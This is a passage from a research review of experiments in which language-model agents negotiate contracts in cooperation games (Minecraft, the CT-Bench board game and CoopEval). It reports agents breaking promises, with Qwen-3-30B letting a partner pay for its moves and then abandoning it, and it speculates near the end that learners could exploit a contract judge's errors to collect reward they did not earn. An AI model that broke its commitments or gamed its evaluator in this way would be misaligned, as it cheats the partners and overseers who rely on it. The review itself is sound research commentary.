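*Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2023) applies the reward transfers of Christoffersen and colleagues to the video game Minecraft. The players are versions of Voyager, an agent that chooses its actions by repeatedly prompting a language model. In two added steps, the agents negotiate a contract in ordinary language and a judge then applies it. Each agent revises its behaviour using its own feedback and the judge's. The contract still changes the agents' rewards, which the game counts in emeralds.

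In one game, two agents called Gizmo and Glitch mine iron and diamonds, which they value differently. Gizmo can earn 48 emeralds from the iron, and Glitch can earn 30 from the diamonds. In the published negotiation, Gizmo proposed in its first message that it mine the iron and Glitch mine the diamonds, and Glitch agreed. They spent the remaining messages negotiating how much Gizmo should pay Glitch.

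| Offer | Payment to Glitch | Gizmo ends with | Glitch ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmo's first | 10 | 38 | 40 |
| Glitch's first | 14 | 34 | 44 |
| Gizmo's second | 9 | 39 | 39 |
| Glitch's second (accepted) | 11 | 37 | 41 |

Glitch asked for 14 because it did not subtract the payment from Gizmo's total, and it told Gizmo that they would end up with equal amounts. The mistake did not reduce welfare, since the total is 78 whatever the payment. Like the contract in the proof of Theorem 3.1, this one specifies who does what and sets a payment that divides the gain. The agents worked out the plan from the values of the ores, without trying other plans first.

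Yocum and colleagues also built a Minecraft version of Cleanup, in which giant mushrooms regrow only while the river has fewer than 7 blocks of slime. They show two contracts that the agents generated, both of which did better than play without a contract. The better one gave each agent a permanent task. The other had the agents swap tasks regularly, which sounds fair, but switching lowered welfare by an amount the agents could hardly have known without playing.

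Yocum (2024), in an MIT thesis also called *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, describes the experiments as preliminary. The experiments show that models can write useful contracts for a game with many steps, but not how often they do.

### A board game with breakable promises

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Their benchmark, CT-Bench, is based on Colored Trails, an older board game for studying negotiation. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top-left corner of a 4-by-4 board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. Each move uses up one chip of the colour of the square the player enters. Seven squares are red, seven are blue, and the start and goal are green. Each player has 14 chips of their own colour and two green ones.

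A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left. A player that doesn't reach it gets nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so a player that uses only its own chips ends with 10 chips and 70 points. Together, the two players can earn at most 140 points.

The benchmark has 80 boards of three types.

| Board type | Boards | Who can reach the goal alone |
|---|---|---|
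| Independent | 20 | Both players |
| Mutually dependent | 20 | Neither, because each needs two chips from the other |
| Asymmetric | 40 | Only Red |

In the main version of the game, players can't swap chips. They can only promise to pay for some of each other's moves, and they can break these promises. A player that has already passed the squares it couldn't pay for has nothing more to gain from keeping its promises.

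Wyse and colleagues tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Haiku-4.5, Meta's LLaMA Maverick and LLaMA Scout, and two sizes of Qwen-3 (235B and 30B). Each played against a copy of itself. The players were prompted to care only about their own score and to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit. All six models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

### Three forms of contract

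Before the first move, the players had up to eight turns to agree on a contract. The researchers compared three forms:

- In a template contract, the players agree on which squares each will pay for when the other enters them. A judge model turns the conversation into a list in a fixed format, and both players must confirm it. Software then transfers the chips automatically. A player that can't pay gets a score of 0 for the whole game.
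- In a plain-language contract, the players negotiate over squares in the same way, but nobody writes a list. The judge reads the whole conversation at every move and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
- In a points contract, each player promises the other between 0 and 20 of its final points if it reaches the goal. The judge writes these numbers into a fixed format, both players confirm them, and software transfers the points at the end.

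The judge was always Qwen-3-235B, which was also one of the six models that played. The table gives averages over all six models. Joint reward is the share of the possible 140 points that the two players earned. The mutual gain column covers only asymmetric boards and shows how often both players did better than they could have alone.

| Contract | Joint reward | Both reached the goal | Both gained | Players signed |
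|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0% | – |
| Template | 0.89 | 79% | 6% | 80% |
| Plain language | 0.75 | 57% | 9% | 87% |
| Points | 0.78 | 62% | 10% | 92% |

Only the template contract clearly raised the joint reward. Of the 60 boards where at least one player needed help, it had the highest finishing rate, or tied for it, on 45, compared with 6 for playing without a contract.

Players did well with every form on independent boards, where a contract has nothing to fix. On mutually dependent boards, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a template and only 46% with plain language. Wyse and colleagues don't state the rates for asymmetric boards in the text, but the averages allow a rough estimate. Assuming both players always finished on independent boards, they both finished on about 40% of asymmetric boards without a contract, about the same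 with plain language, and nearly 70% with a template.

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the joint rewards for each one.

| Model | No contract | Template | Plain language | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Maverick | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Haiku-4.5 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA Scout | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
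| Qwen-3-235B | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The three models that did worst without a contract got almost all the benefit of the template. Plain-language contracts also helped those three, but less, and made the other three worse off.

In a second version of the game, players could swap chips on the spot, so neither had to trust the other. The template raised the joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84, while plain language lowered it to 0.73. Without any contract, both players gained on 20% of asymmetric boards, twice the best rate in the main version. The template's larger benefit in the main version therefore seems to come mostly from making promises binding.

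### Why the stronger player rarely gained

On an asymmetric board, Red can get 70 points alone while Blue gets 0, so there is plenty to share if Red helps. Blue's average reward was 68% higher with a template contract than without one, but Red's didn't change significantly.

The terms of the contracts explain part of this. On asymmetric boards, 49% of template contracts had each player pay for the same number of squares. Red loses 5 points for each square it pays for and saves 5 for each square Blue pays for. If both take the shortest route, an even exchange leaves Red with the 70 points it could have got alone.

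A points contract can give Red a reason to help. In one published negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red asked Blue for 20 points and settled for 18, and Red owed Blue no points in return. If Blue needed one red chip, Red would end with 70 − 5 + 18 = 83 points and Blue with 57.

GPT-4.1 signed a points contract in every game but never achieved a mutual gain on any of the 40 asymmetric boards, which it played five times each. A points contract changes only what the outcome is worth, so the players still have to arrange for Red to pay for Blue's moves, and Red has to keep its promise.

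The models responded only weakly to the new incentives. On some mutually dependent boards, one player controls the squares next to the goal and can strand the other. Such players broke 30% of their promises at those squares without a contract, and still broke 21% with a points contract. Paying for a move costs 5 points, so a player gains by keeping its promise if it is due more than 5 points when its partner finishes. Contracts could offer up to 20 points, though some may have offered less than 5.

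These models had to work out this connection within a single game, but an agent trained under the contract could learn it over many episodes. The weak results of points contracts are therefore poor evidence against reward transfers between trained agents.

### Why plain language did worse

The agreements players negotiated were about equally useful with and without the template. On mutually dependent boards, players used about 2.6 covered squares per game in both cases. The two players need four chips from each other in total, so they usually had to promise each other a little more help during the game.

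Players proposed 3.0 such promises per game and accepted 1.4 with a template, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with plain language. When players declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 74% of the time with a template and 94% with plain language. Wyse and colleagues suggest that players relied too heavily on the plain-language agreement and so overlooked what it left out.

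But besides changing the wording, the template gives both players a short list to confirm, which makes a missing square easier to notice. A plain-English list that both players had to confirm might work just as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

The results for plain language are also less certain. When GPT-4.1 played each board five times instead of once, its finishing rate changed by 10 percentage points with plain language, but by only about 3 with a template. The other models played each board only once.

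Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that the judge had approved under plain-language contracts and found three errors (0.26%). In each case, the judge had confused a square with a nearby one that the agreement mentioned. The check included only approved moves, so it doesn't measure how often the judge refused a move that the agreement covered. Those errors could be more serious because they might leave a player stranded with a score of 0.

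### Partners that don't keep their word

The researchers also paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on the mutually dependent boards. The table shows each pair's combined score out of 140, averaged over the two choices of who played Red.

| Contract | GPT-4.1 with Haiku-4.5 | GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 132 | 31 |
| Template | 120 | 107 |
| Plain language | 86 | 61 |
| Points | 129 | 21 |

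Haiku-4.5 kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1, so the pair did well without a contract and slightly worse with a template. Qwen-3-30B broke almost all its promises. As Red, it let GPT-4.1 pay for its moves, reached the goal and then stopped helping. As Blue, it turned down trades that would have benefited it.

The template more than tripled the second pair's score because the software transferred the chips automatically, without relying on Qwen-3-30B to cooperate. The points contract gave Qwen-3-30B an incentive to help but did not force it to, and the pair scored even lower than without a contract. Each average covers only about 40 games, but the gap between 107 and 21 is too large to be sampling error.

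### Contracts compared with reputation, repetition and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of getting selfish models to cooperate. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played one another in every combination, three times each.

They used four one-shot games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player Public Goods game. In the third, the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other. In the fourth, the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

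Under the repetition mechanism, the same players meet for many rounds. Under reputation, players meet new partners and see how those partners behaved before. A mediator plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can see in advance. Contracts are the zero-sum payments described earlier.

For mediators and contracts, every model in a game wrote a proposal. The models then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the players could still reject the winning one.

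In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are rescaled from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
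| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts had the best average, but most of their lead over mediators came from the Public Goods game. In the Trust Game, repetition and mediators did better. In a fifth game, the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, contracts did worst of all the mechanisms, though still better than having no mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B struggled with contracts in that game, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

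The models usually wrote sound contracts. In the Public Goods game, 94% of the proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% did. In the Trust Game, Claude's proposals succeeded 83% of the time but the other models' only 50–67%, perhaps because the game is asymmetric. If one player has invested, the other gives up 10 points by sharing the returns, so a fine for keeping them must be at least 10. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the temptation to defect is only 1 point, and the same fine works for both players.

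A group needs only one good proposal, as long as its members recognise it. In most of the games, at least one contract won every player's approval 70–90% of the time. Players then accepted the winning contract even more often.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to whichever models earned the most. Repetition, mediators and contracts then all reached at least 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. The advantage of contracts therefore depends on weaker models being present. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a good mediator but were more likely to accept a good contract and act on it.

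Some models earned little under contracts even though the group gained. In the Public Goods game, universal defection gives each player 1 and full cooperation gives each 1.5. With contracts, the average was 1.44, but Claude got only 0.85 while Qwen3-30B got 1.78. Claude's figure is very uncertain, with a reported error of 0.62. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An agent acting for a company or person could lose money this way, and the loss wouldn't be visible in the group's total.

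The theoretical guarantee is also weaker here than in Theorem 3.1. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts allow a subgame-perfect equilibrium with full cooperation, but also one in which everyone rejects the contract and defects. Theorem 3.1 rules out such failures by assuming a single proposer and agents that accept any offer that benefits them. With several proposals and a vote, good outcomes depend on the models expecting one another to accept.

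### Facts from the prompt and forms fixed by people

The models negotiated a contract in a few messages, while a MOCA run in Cleanup takes 10,000 episodes. But in both benchmarks the prompts included much of what a reinforcement learner has to discover. Tewolde and colleagues explained each game and the available actions. Wyse and colleagues gave each player its own best route, the other player's best route, and the chips each route required. In a warehouse where nobody knows why deliveries are slow, a prompt could not include the cause, so a model would have to guess it from general knowledge or records.

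People also still chose the form of the contract. A CT-Bench template can cover any of the 14 coloured squares for the player that lacks that colour, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible contracts. There are only 21 × 21 = 441 possible points contracts in whole numbers. The language models did better with the larger space, since they could read the relevant squares from the routes in their prompts. Agents that had to try contracts one by one would find the larger space harder.

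None of the three contract forms let players combine squares with points. With a form that did, Red could commit to paying for the squares that Blue needed on an asymmetric board, and Blue could pay Red for them in points. Both could gain, and neither would have to rely on the other's promise, because the software would deliver the chips. The models could not propose such a contract, however well they understood the game. The designers of CT-Bench had limited expressiveness by hand, much as the designers of the Cleanup and Harvest contracts did when they fixed the trigger.

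### The cost of judging every move

A template requires the judge only once, to turn the negotiation into a list, while a plain-language contract requires it at every move. That is practical in a game of a dozen moves, but a training run in Cleanup has 10 million steps, and one reading per step would mean 10 million calls to a language model. At an error rate of 0.26%, the judge would make about 26,000 mistakes.

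Reinforcement learners could also learn to exploit those mistakes. If a judge regularly confused two neighbouring patches of river, an agent could learn to clean whichever was easier and receive the reward for the other. Random errors would mostly add noise, but all three errors in CT-Bench were of the same kind.

Code avoids the repeated readings but can't handle events that its author didn't foresee. Wyse and colleagues note that precise contracts may therefore do worse in changeable environments. Suppose a contract fines any warehouse robot that stands within a metre of a charger for more than a minute. Software would also fine a robot that had broken down there. A judge could excuse it under a contract that read only "don't block the chargers". But the robots would then have to learn to predict what the judge counts as blocking, which could take many episodes.

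### Training learners on a shortlist

None of these three projects trained reinforcement learners under contracts written by a language model. One way would be for the model to draft triggers as code while MOCA's random practice covers the payment amounts. The earlier warehouse example had 200 candidate rules. With ten possible payments for each rule, there are 2,000 contracts, so 9,000 practice episodes would give each contract an average of 4.5 episodes. If a language model cut the list to five rules, there would be 50 contracts with an average of 180 episodes each.

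Researchers would also have to check that the code detects the intended event, because a rule that pays agents for firing the cleaning beam is easy to write but useless. If all five rules led to low welfare, the designer could add the results to the prompt and generate new drafts. Each new set of drafts would need its own training, so the saving depends on how soon a good trigger appears among them.
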